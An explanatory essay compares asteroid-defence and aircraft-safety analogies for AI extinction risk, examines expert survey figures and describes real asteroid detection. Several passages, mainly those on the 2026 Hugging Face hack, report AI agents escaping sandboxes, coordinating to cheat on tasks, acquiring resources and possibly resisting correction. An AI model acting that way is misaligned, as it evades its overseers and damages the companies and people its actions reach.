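# Asteroid Defence or Aircraft Safety: Two Analogies for AI Risk and the Policies They Suggest

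## What are the two comparisons, and who makes them?

Some people who argue about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with an asteroid on course for Earth, a threat that calls for urgent joint action before it arrives. Others compare it with jet aircraft, which engineers made very safe over several decades without first solving "the safety problem". Those who use the asteroid comparison usually want exceptional measures. At first, those who used the aircraft comparison mostly wanted to show that such measures were unnecessary, but by 2026 some were using it to argue for binding regulation.

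Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the asteroid comparison to a wide readership in April 2023. A month earlier the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had urged AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) asked TIME's readers to suppose that astronomers had found a large inbound asteroid, and that half of them gave it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He wrote that people would expect a mission to deflect it. Yet half of AI researchers gave AI the same chance, he said, and the most influential responses had been "denial, mockery, and resignation". (The figure covers only researchers who answered a 2022 survey, and about five in six of those invited did not.) His title comes from *Don't Look Up*,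 a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect an approaching comet but lose out to lobbyists and celebrity gossip. The film satirised the response to climate change, but Tegmark thought it fitted AI even better.

Yann LeCun makes the jet engine comparison. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta when he made the comparison and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* quotes him as saying that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because the turbojet had not yet been invented. Engineers later built it and made it extremely reliable, and LeCun expects the same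 of AI.

The date in the comparison varies. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* reproduces a slide that gives the year as 1920, and LeCun adds that safety will come through "a process of iterative refinement", meaning that engineers use a machine, study its failures and correct the design. His argument contains two claims. The first is that it is too early to work on the safety of a machine that does not exist. The second is that repeated correction will make the machine safe once it does exist. Either could be true without the other, and only the first gets weaker as AI improves.

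### Superintelligence, misalignment and extinction risk

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ slightly. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about the technology, require that the system substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, so a program that only beats every human at chess would not qualify.

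In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Newcomers to the dispute often assume he thinks such machines are impossible. He does object to the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence", because he considers human intelligence itself specialised (a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess).

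Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers or users intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. Tegmark gives the example of the West African black rhino, which people drove extinct because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns, not because they hated it. Misalignment in a weak system is usually a nuisance, such as when a program cheats on the task its user set. The warnings concern a system that is both misaligned and superintelligent, because its makers might be unable to correct it or switch it off.

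Extinction risk from AI is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Surveys often combine this with permanent human disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, so a survey figure may not estimate extinction alone. The figures are also judgements, and they change. Bensinger and his co-authors quote Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years, and saying in April 2024 that the existential threat is more than 50%.

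### How an argument from analogy works

Both comparisons are arguments from analogy. In the standard form of such an argument, a familiar case (the source) shares some features with the case in question (the target). The source has a further feature, and the arguer infers that the target probably has it too.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a roundabout at a dangerous junction. A neighbouring town built one, and crashes there fell by half. The neighbour's junction is the source of the analogy, and the town's own junction is the target. Because the two share a layout and a volume of traffic, the councillors infer that crashes will fall at their junction too. But hundreds of children cycle through it every morning, and hardly anyone cycled through the neighbour's. This is a disanalogy, a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. A difference in the colour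 of the road signs is not a disanalogy, because it has no effect on crashes. The strength of the inference therefore depends on whether the shared features produced the result in the source and whether some difference would stop them producing it in the target, much more than on the number of similarities and differences.

In the asteroid argument, the source is an asteroid heading for Earth and the target is superintelligence. The shared features are a substantial chance, in experts' judgment, of killing everyone, and some time to act. The inference is that superintelligence, like the asteroid, deserves an emergency response. Unlike asteroids, though, AI is something companies build on purpose and expect to profit from, and many people want what it offers. People disagree about whether that difference invalidates the inference or only makes the emergency harder to manage.

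The aviation objection compares AI at or beyond human level to a turbojet, or sometimes an airliner. Both are complicated machines, dangerous if badly made, that engineers can design and test. People who make this objection infer that engineers will make AI safe by ordinary means. A critic will point out that an aircraft has no goals of its own and cannot outwit the people inspecting it.

Tegmark infers what people ought to do given a certain level of danger, while LeCun infers what will happen. Someone can therefore accept that a 10% chance of extinction would justify an emergency response and still agree with LeCun, if they think the chance is far lower. The aviation comparison is best read as an objection to the 10% estimate, not to the principle that people should deflect asteroids.

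The comparisons also differ in that Tegmark's asteroid is hypothetical, so he can give it whatever probability his argument needs, while aviation has an actual history. Some of that history is awkward for the people who cite it. When LeCun said in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun* that airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, the editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died in this trial and error.

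### Where the two sides part

The deepest disagreement, touched on in that editors' note, is probably whether people would survive a serious failure and learn from it. After an air crash, investigators can recover the wreckage, find the fault and have it fixed in every other aircraft of that type, but nobody would be left to investigate an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Bensinger and colleagues compare superintelligence to the asteroid because they expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods. LeCun thinks this gets the order of events wrong. In the TIME interview, he said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk, believes a slightly flawed superintelligence would take over as soon as someone switched it on. LeCun compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping the tests and sending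 a thousand people across the ocean in it. "Of course, that would be stupid," he said, meaning that nobody would do it.

Much then depends on how well tests of weaker systems predict the behaviour of stronger ones. If early versions fail in small ways that resemble the large failures to come, engineers can learn from them and LeCun's comparison holds. If a system behaves well while it is weak and fails only once it is powerful enough to resist correction, the early tests will mislead engineers. Aviation cannot settle which of these is true of AI, since no aircraft has ever become able to resist correction and behaved differently as a result.

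They also disagree about how soon advanced AI could arrive. In August 2025 Bensinger and colleagues wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades off. LeCun had given a longer estimate a month earlier, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said that five years was the least he could imagine for being on "a good path" to human-level intelligence, and that ten or more was possible. Brown University (2026) reported that in April 2026 he still thought a good path was five years away at the very best. He argues that large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are not enough, and that the field still needs several conceptual breakthroughs.

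However, LeCun's timeline for AI fits poorly with his comparison. He says airliners took decades to become safe, but he also told the 2025 audience that machines matching or surpassing people in pretty much all domains might arrive "within the next decade". If both are right, engineers would have much less time with AI than they had with jets. LeCun answers that the machines will improve gradually, passing through something like the intelligence of a rat or a cat, and that engineers can work on safety along the way. This may be true, but it is a forecast about AI, and the history of aviation is not evidence for it.

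Finally, they disagree about whether anyone has established the danger. In Tegmark's analogy, astronomers have already found the asteroid, but people still dispute whether the threat from AI exists, and recent events have not settled the question. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". LeCun said the agents had done what people asked of them, and that the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". By contrast, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe the same summer as one in which agents broke loose, coordinated to cheat on their tasks and tried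 to acquire resources.

The hack is real evidence that AI agents can get out of their makers' control and do damage. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, which would take far greater abilities than breaking into a company's computers. LeCun's diagnosis is less comforting than he makes it sound. He expects careful engineering to make AI safe, but he also told Forlini that many AI labs, whose engineers would have to do that work, lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

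### Two rival images

People contrasted the asteroid and aircraft analogies almost from the start. Within days of Tegmark's essay, *Max Tegmark's new Time article* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement that has worked a good deal on AI risk. The post recommended the essay as an introduction for newcomers and summarized its central idea as "An asteroid with a 10% risk of killing humanity is bad". It also predicted that "someone like LeCun" would now find it a lot harder to come up with what it sarcastically called a "genius equivalence" between asteroid safety and airplane safety.

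This short post, by someone already on Tegmark's side, shows that by April 2023 at least some readers saw the two comparisons as competitors and thought that whichever one the public adopted would make the other side's case harder to argue. It has no bearing on which comparison is better. Its prediction is hard to assess. LeCun kept talking about airplanes, so he did not need to equate them with asteroids.

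Tegmark is still the main person making the asteroid comparison. Later in 2023 he told TIME that *Don't Look Up* showed where humanity was heading, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". More people now use the aircraft comparison, and they no longer agree with one another. LeCun still uses it. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he told an audience in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets. But in the 2025 conversation his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, had already told him that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world.

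In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took up the aircraft comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likening the most capable models to airplanes to argue for mandatory testing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he published another essay on 30 November, with five principles for AI legislation, as the Democrats prepared to take control of the US Congress. On the same day, BrooklynDad_Defiant! (2026), in the political newsletter post *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?*, compared a Nobel laureate's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity to the odds of a plane crash. The post used the airliner as a warning about AI, although it is LeCun's standard example of a machine that engineers made safe.

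## What does the asteroid argument claim, and on what evidence?

Tegmark never lays his argument out in steps, but it has four:

1. Experts give AI a sizeable chance of causing human extinction.
2. If experts gave an inbound asteroid the same chance, people ought to respond urgently and on a large scale.
3. No difference between AI and an asteroid makes that response right for one and wrong for the other.
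4. So people ought to respond to AI urgently and on a large scale.

Tegmark words the asteroid step as a prediction, "you might expect humanity to shift into high gear", but the conclusion depends on what humanity ought to do. People's failure to deflect the comet in *Don't Look Up* doesn't make deflecting it a bad idea. The dispute is over whether to believe the experts' figure, and whether AI differs from an asteroid in some way that matters.

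The arithmetic that makes 10% sound like an emergency is short. About 8 billion people are alive, and 10% of 8 billion is 800 million, so a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. ("Expected" has its mathematical sense, an average over the possible outcomes. The sum counts nine cases out of ten as no deaths and the tenth as everyone.)

The mathematician Timothy Gowers did a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he explained why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He estimated that if mathematicians cut the risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million expected lives. He joined because he did not know how worried he should be, so a person can find the calculation persuasive without believing the 10% figure.

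The sum is meaningful only if a figure like 10% measures something, which many people doubt. It also treats a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone as equal to the certain loss of a tenth of humanity. Anyone who cares about people not yet born will think the chance of extinction much worse, because a population that loses a tenth of its members can recover. The sum leaves out any good AI does in the other nine cases, and it doesn't show how much any particular remedy is worth. Gowers's version is more useful here because he counts only the reduction in risk that somebody's work achieves, but nobody knows whether a given institute achieves a reduction of 0.1% or none.

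Even at a 1% chance, the expected deaths are 80 million, so discrediting the 10% figure would not refute the argument, though sceptics sometimes write as though it would. To reject the conclusion, a sceptic has to argue that the chance is thousands of times smaller, or that the proposed measures would not reduce it.

### "There is no asteroid"

Most of Tegmark's essay lists dismissals of AI risk, which he rewrites as things people might say about the asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the view that machines can never match human intelligence, because intelligence is mysterious and exists only in brains. Tegmark calls this carbon chauvinism. He says that intelligence is information processing and that it makes no difference whether carbon or silicon atoms do it.

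This is a fair answer to the view he attacks, but the better-known sceptics hold a different one. LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain eventually. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, published *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026, the day after several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. "We have no idea how to create such machines," writes Newport (2026), and "We don't even know if they're possible." He thinks that if they are possible, they are "many, many key technical innovations away", and that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough.

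Tegmark's answer to this comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a smarter successor, which could build an even smarter one. The limits of today's language models would then matter little, because the machines would find a better design themselves. Newport calls this idea "warmed-over" and a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people avoid the technical details.

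Newport is right that Good's argument has a gap. It starts from a machine that already outdoes the best human designers and does not explain how anyone would build one. Newport asserts that the gap is wide but does not argue for this in the post. AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a version of Good's argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

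### "It won't hit us for a long time"

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark's reply depends on the accuracy of two forecasts. Hinton had recently cut his estimate for general-purpose AI from 20–50 years to 20 or less, and a prediction market put the gap between general-purpose AI and superintelligence at under a year.

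Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had also used an asteroid, in an answer he had already given Ng that does not depend on them. The answer appears in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in a magazine article he based on it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. In the article, Russell supposes that astronomers detect a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, and asks whether people would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. He thinks they would begin an emergency project at once, "because we can't say in advance how much time is needed".

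When to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If an asteroid is due in 2069, people can wait until 2059 to start if deflecting it takes ten years, but they must start by 2029 if it takes forty. A distant arrival date is therefore no reason to wait when nobody knows how long the solution will take.

Russell stipulates that his asteroid will hit Earth in 2069, so his example cannot be evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and he does not offer it as such. Tegmark stipulates a probability of impact and gives no date. People who confuse the two examples may think Russell has argued for a high chance of extinction, when he has argued only about when to start preparing. Someone who thinks the chance is negligible can accept his argument and still see no reason to prepare for AI.

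The blog Slate Star Codex, in its *Book Review* of *Human Compatible*, describes Russell as arguing for "a much weaker proposition" than Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject famous. Russell assumes only that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and his argument doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. The review also reproduces a quotation that closes Russell's chapter on the debate, according to which sceptics and believers both want "a couple of bright people" working on preliminary aspects of the problem, and neither side wants to ban AI research. This is far less than the worldwide emergency project Russell says the asteroid would get.

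LeCun's turbojet analogy raises a difficulty for Russell's asteroid argument. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, but nobody yet knows how a superintelligent machine will work, so people who start early might prepare for the wrong kind of machine. Russell would answer that the problem he fears already exists. He thinks it comes from giving machines a fixed objective that people have specified badly, and he cites social media algorithms that learned to manipulate users into clicking.

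### Distraction, value and China

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Tegmark lists many of these harms, says he supports more work on all of them, and replies that nobody would keep quiet about an inbound asteroid because it distracts from climate change. He is right about the asteroid, and the complaint has little force of its own. Talking about extinction is not a distraction if the chance of it is anywhere near 10%, and a baseless estimate would be a flaw whether or not it distracted anyone.

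When Anthropic employees spoke out in September 2026, the company's head of alignment science wrote of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Amanda Shendruk, who writes the newsletter Not-Ship, objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that the figure sounds scientific and lends "a sense of authority to an otherwise wild claim". The Tom's Hardware headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* leads with the figure, which is the kind of use she objects to.

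Newport rejects the danger Tegmark describes but, unusually, still wants someone to restrain the companies. He thinks the pursuit of superintelligence makes them reckless, gives the Hugging Face hack as his example, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

The objection "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" is harder for Tegmark to answer, because AI, unlike an asteroid, may bring enormous benefits to set against the risk. Grace and colleagues found in the 2023 survey that 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. People sometimes accept a 10% chance of death for a large enough benefit, as patients do when they agree to a dangerous operation.

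Tegmark replies that superintelligence has a huge upside only "if it's aligned". If people could still build an aligned one later, waiting would only delay the benefit. That is a good reply, but people will die in the meantime of diseases that AI might have cured, and a patient with a month to live would choose the operation now. It is hard to decide how much delay to accept for more safety, and the asteroid analogy doesn't help, because nobody loses anything when an asteroid misses.

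Tegmark says the loudest objection he hears is "But China!", meaning that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. In his analogy, this is a plan to make the asteroid hit the United States first. He doubts that a six-month pause would change who wins, and he calls the contest a "suicide race" that only the AI can win. Calling it suicide is a much stronger claim than the one he started from. If the chance of extinction is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the race, and a government that dreads a rival's victory may decide to take part. The race is suicidal only if extinction is nearly certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute believes something like that, but it goes well beyond what half of AI researchers reported. Tegmark also concedes that "no player can pause alone", which is much of what his opponents say.

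He has a better answer for people who think superintelligence is inevitable. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (October 2025), he said the belief that people always build whatever promises profit and power is "obviously not true if you look at historical facts".

### Who are the "half of AI researchers"?

Most of these replies persuade only readers who already accept that experts see a sizeable chance of extinction, and Tegmark's evidence for that is one survey. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in the summer of 2022. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%. Each person got a random selection of the questions,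 so each question about extinction had far fewer than 738 answers. Grace and colleagues ran the survey again in October 2023, with 2,778 respondents drawn from six venues.

| Respondents gave a probability that | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| the long-run effect of human-level AI will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559; 5%; 14% | 2,704; 5%; 9% |
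| AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 149; 5%; 15.7% | 1,321; 5%; 16.2% |
| human inability to control AI will cause the same | 162; 10%; 20.5% | 661; 10%; 19.4% |
| AI advances will cause the same within 100 years | not asked | 655; 5%; 14.4% |

Two of the 2022 results could be the source of "half". On the question about extremely bad outcomes, 48% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and a quarter gave 0%. On the question about losing control, the median was 10%, so half of the 162 people who answered gave 10% or more. Fewer than half gave 10% or more on the question closest to Tegmark's own wording, about AI advances causing extinction. Its median was 5%, so at least half of the 149 people who answered gave 5% or less. Tegmark's sentence would be accurate if it said that nearly half of the researchers who replied gave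 at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. By the autumn of 2023 that share had fallen to 38%, though it was between 41% and 51% on the three narrower questions.

The median estimate was higher for AI ending humanity through loss of control than for AI ending humanity in any way, though the first is only one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that the more specific story might seem more probable because it is easier to picture. The same gap appeared in 2023 with much larger groups, so chance is no longer a good explanation.

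Expected deaths also depend on how the answers are combined. The median of 5% gives 400 million. A minority of very worried people raise the mean to about 16%, which gives about 1.3 billion. The annual risk depends on the period an estimate covers. A 5% chance spread evenly over 100 years is about one in 2,000 each year. The estimate from Anthropic's head of alignment science is equivalent to more than one in 100 each year, about twenty times as high.

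Only 149 people answered the survey's question about extinction because it was shown to a small random group. Critics often cite the number as if the other respondents had seen the question and declined to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. A small random group makes a result less precise but doesn't bias it, and the median was the same when 1,321 people answered the question a year after the 149 did.

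The 83% who never replied in 2022 are a more serious worry, because people who fear AI may be keener to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by introducing the 2022 questionnaire as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence", without mentioning extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered anything reached the final page, so few people can have quit because of the questions about extinction. The most persuasive evidence against this bias is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

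*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a separate survey run mostly in 2019, compared respondents with non-respondents. The respondents had somewhat less influential publication records and more often worked in universities, but the comparison showed no worrying bias. Yet their median probability for an extremely bad outcome, on a similar question, was only 2%.

Selection can have a very large effect on survey estimates when respondents know the subject and choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper, reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. Their mean estimate of the risk beforehand was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Some of that difference comes from changes in the questions' wording and two more years of AI progress.

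Response bias probably does not explain the 5% median. The checks in AI Impacts' FAQ mostly concern that median, so there is less evidence about how bias affects the share of respondents who answered 10% or more, the figure Tegmark uses.

Even a perfect sample would leave doubts about what the answers mean. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. They gave far lower estimates after seeing the odds of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%.

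Expertise in AI also doesn't imply expertise in forecasting, or even in AI safety. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that many had limited exposure to AI safety's core concepts. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought more about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, though people who are already worried may also think about it more. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction, the only outcome in Tegmark's sentence.

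Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ lists the results as "coming soon". The newest large survey of experts, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers smaller disasters. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and its members see one another's answers in between. In late 2025 its 272 experts judged that, if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. With practical countermeasures, they judged that the number would fall to five. "Catastrophic" here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people are one eight-thousandth of humanity, so the study cannot be used to update Tegmark's figure, though it does give governments reasons to act.

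### Would you board the plane?

A month before Tegmark's essay, a historian and two technology critics used the 2022 survey in a different analogy. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers of The New York Times whether they would board an airplane if half the engineers who built it said there was a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone on it.

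They described the survey more loosely than Tegmark did. They wrote that half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Two groups answered questions with that wording, and only the 162 people asked about losing control had a median of 10%. AI Impacts had also chosen its sample from researchers who had published at two conferences, whether or not they had any connection to a leading company.

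The plane analogy uses an image from aviation to support the same conclusion as the asteroid argument. In one respect it fits AI better than the asteroid does, because the people giving the warning built the machine. The analogy is persuasive because readers know that airliners almost never crash.

But a passenger can refuse to board, and Harari and colleagues complain that companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane, so the public doesn't really have that choice. Whether to board also depends on what the passenger would leave behind. Most people would give up a holiday to avoid a 10% chance of death, but many would accept that risk to escape a war.

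The question was still circulating in November 2026, when BrooklynDad_Defiant! had a stewardess give the warning and added a bottle of water with a 10% chance of being poisoned. That version mentions no engineers, and its 10% figure rests on Hinton's judgment alone, although he is better qualified than most to make that estimate.

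## How does real asteroid defence work, and can AI risk be handled the same way?

Tegmark gives his asteroid a probability of impact, and his readers assume that somebody could deflect it. Astronomers start without a probability or any assurance that deflection is possible. They have to find an asteroid and then work out whether it will hit Earth, and people plan to deflect it only if the risk looks too high. Some of this work has no counterpart in AI.

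### Finding asteroids

Planetary defence became an organised effort after 1994, when pieces of a comet crashed into Jupiter, according to Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025). In 1998 NASA, under pressure from Congress, committed to finding within ten years 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than 1 km across, which could cause damage worldwide if they hit. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 m across by 2020, because asteroids of that size can devastate a region, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

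NASA has reached the 1 km target but is far from the 140 m one. A NASA tally lists 874 asteroids above 1 km, with about 50 left to find, and 11,373 above 140 m, with about 14,000 left. The catalogue is therefore roughly 95% complete above 1 km and 45% complete above 140 m. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the latter figure at about 40% in February 2026.

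Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids they have missed from how often their telescopes pick up ones they already know. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids a telescope detects are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 95% complete, provided the missing ones are no harder to detect.

Undiscovered asteroids could still do a lot of harm. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio, 2021) cites a NASA analysis in which a 140 m asteroid could kill about 50,000 people and a 600 m one 5 million. Smaller objects often arrive without warning. The one that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 m across and injured more than 1,500 people.

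NASA is building an infrared space telescope called NEO Surveyor to finish the 140 m search. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) puts the telescope's cost at $1.6 billion, up from $1 billion, and estimates that it will need 10 to 12 years of operation after a launch planned for 2028. The search, which Congress wanted done by 2020, will therefore probably last until nearly 2040.

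Searching for asteroids makes people safer even though it doesn't deflect any. Nearly every asteroid that astronomers find turns out to be harmless for the next century, and each one they rule out leaves fewer unknown objects that could hit without warning. NASA estimates that completing the catalogue of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 m across would remove 99% of the risk to people from undetected asteroids.

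AI has no such catalogue, because the systems that people worry about most do not exist yet, whereas the asteroids have been there for billions of years. The nearest equivalent to a sky survey is testing models for dangerous abilities. But once astronomers have a good orbit for an asteroid, they can often rule out an impact for a century, while a clean test result covers only one model and is weak evidence about a more capable one that the same company trains six months later.

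Asteroid tracking is also open to anyone with a telescope. At least 63 observatories and other instruments, some of them privately owned, published observations of the asteroid 2024 YR4, and an independent astronomer in Japan helped confirm its discovery. AI companies, by contrast, keep their newest models on their own servers and decide who may examine them. Governments could require them to give access, so this obstacle is much less fundamental than the lack of a fixed population.

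### Estimating the odds

An asteroid's impact probability often rises before it falls to zero, which looks alarming to people following the news. Early observations of an asteroid fit many slightly different orbits. Analysts calculate where each orbit would put the asteroid on the day it comes close to Earth, and these positions form a long, thin region. The impact probability is roughly the share of that region that Earth covers.

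Suppose the region is a line 1,000,000 km long and every position on it is equally likely. Earth is about 12,750 km across, so it covers 1.3% of the line, and that is the probability of impact. Better observations shrink the line to 400,000 km. Earth is still on it, so the probability rises to 3.2%, although neither the asteroid nor Earth has changed course. More observations shrink the line to 100,000 km, and the probability drops to zero because Earth is no longer on it.

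This is roughly what happened with 2024 YR4. Borzych (2025) reconstructed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, using 900 emails and interviews with 36 specialists.

| Date | Estimated chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% | A survey telescope in Chile discovers the asteroid two days after its closest approach |
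| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% | Further observations fail to bring the odds down |
| 28 January 2025 | 1.2% | NASA notifies other US agencies |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 20 February 2025 | below 1% | New observations rule out most of the remaining impact orbits |
| 25 February 2025 | 0.001% | The European Space Agency (ESA) publishes its revised figure |

The specialists were not surprised. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia, who calculates orbits at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had forecast a 70% chance that the estimated impact probability would pass 1% as observations came in. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) described the rise and fall as a well understood pattern.

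For another year, the asteroid still had a small chance of hitting the Moon, estimated at 4.3% by early 2026. Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope that February ruled this out, and NASA (2026) now expects a miss by 21,200 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of about 61 m and reports that no impact on Earth or the Moon is possible for at least 100 years.

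The odds fell because this asteroid was going to miss, but another that causes a similar scare could hit. Out of a hundred asteroids that each have a 1% chance of hitting Earth, astronomers should expect about one to hit.

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how much attention an asteroid deserves. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with the damage it would do. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1, and they usually drop back to 0 within weeks. The asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3, which means at least a 1% chance of a collision capable of localised destruction. The only other asteroid to reach that level in the past 25 years was Apophis, which is 335 m across and whose chance of impact peaked at 2.7% in 2004.

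Tegmark's asteroid would be at level 6 or 7, the levels for large objects that pose a serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe. At these levels, the scale's guidance is that governments should make contingency plans and astronomers should urgently determine whether the object will hit.

Space agencies had agreed what to do long before the asteroid 2024 YR4 appeared. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object more than 10 m across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. A separate group of space agencies considers planning a mission if the object is also more than 50 m across and could hit within 50 years. 2024 YR4 met those conditions, but in February 2025 the group decided that it was too early to recommend a mission, because the possible impact was nearly eight years away and more data would arrive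 by May.

The same procedure doesn't work for AI, because nobody has an equation for calculating the chance of extinction from observations of today's models. When the estimated risk from asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, three centres working independently put the chance of impact at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, and all three estimates then fell sharply. The AI researchers surveyed in 2022 disagreed widely, and new evidence doesn't reliably settle such disagreements. LeCun and Yudkowsky drew opposite conclusions from the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026, which two astronomers would not do with a new measurement of an asteroid's position.

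The space agencies could also wait, because they knew the date of the possible impact and roughly when better data would come. With AI, nobody can promise that the estimates will improve before someone builds a dangerous system, which is a reason to fund better measurement early. The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo radar telescope would probably have ruled out 2024 YR4 as a threat soon after its discovery, but the telescope had collapsed in 2020 and nobody had replaced it.

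### Moving an asteroid

An asteroid hits Earth only if both reach the same place at the same time. Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives several minutes early or late will miss. Deflecting one therefore mostly means changing its speed slightly, long in advance, so that it arrives at a different time.

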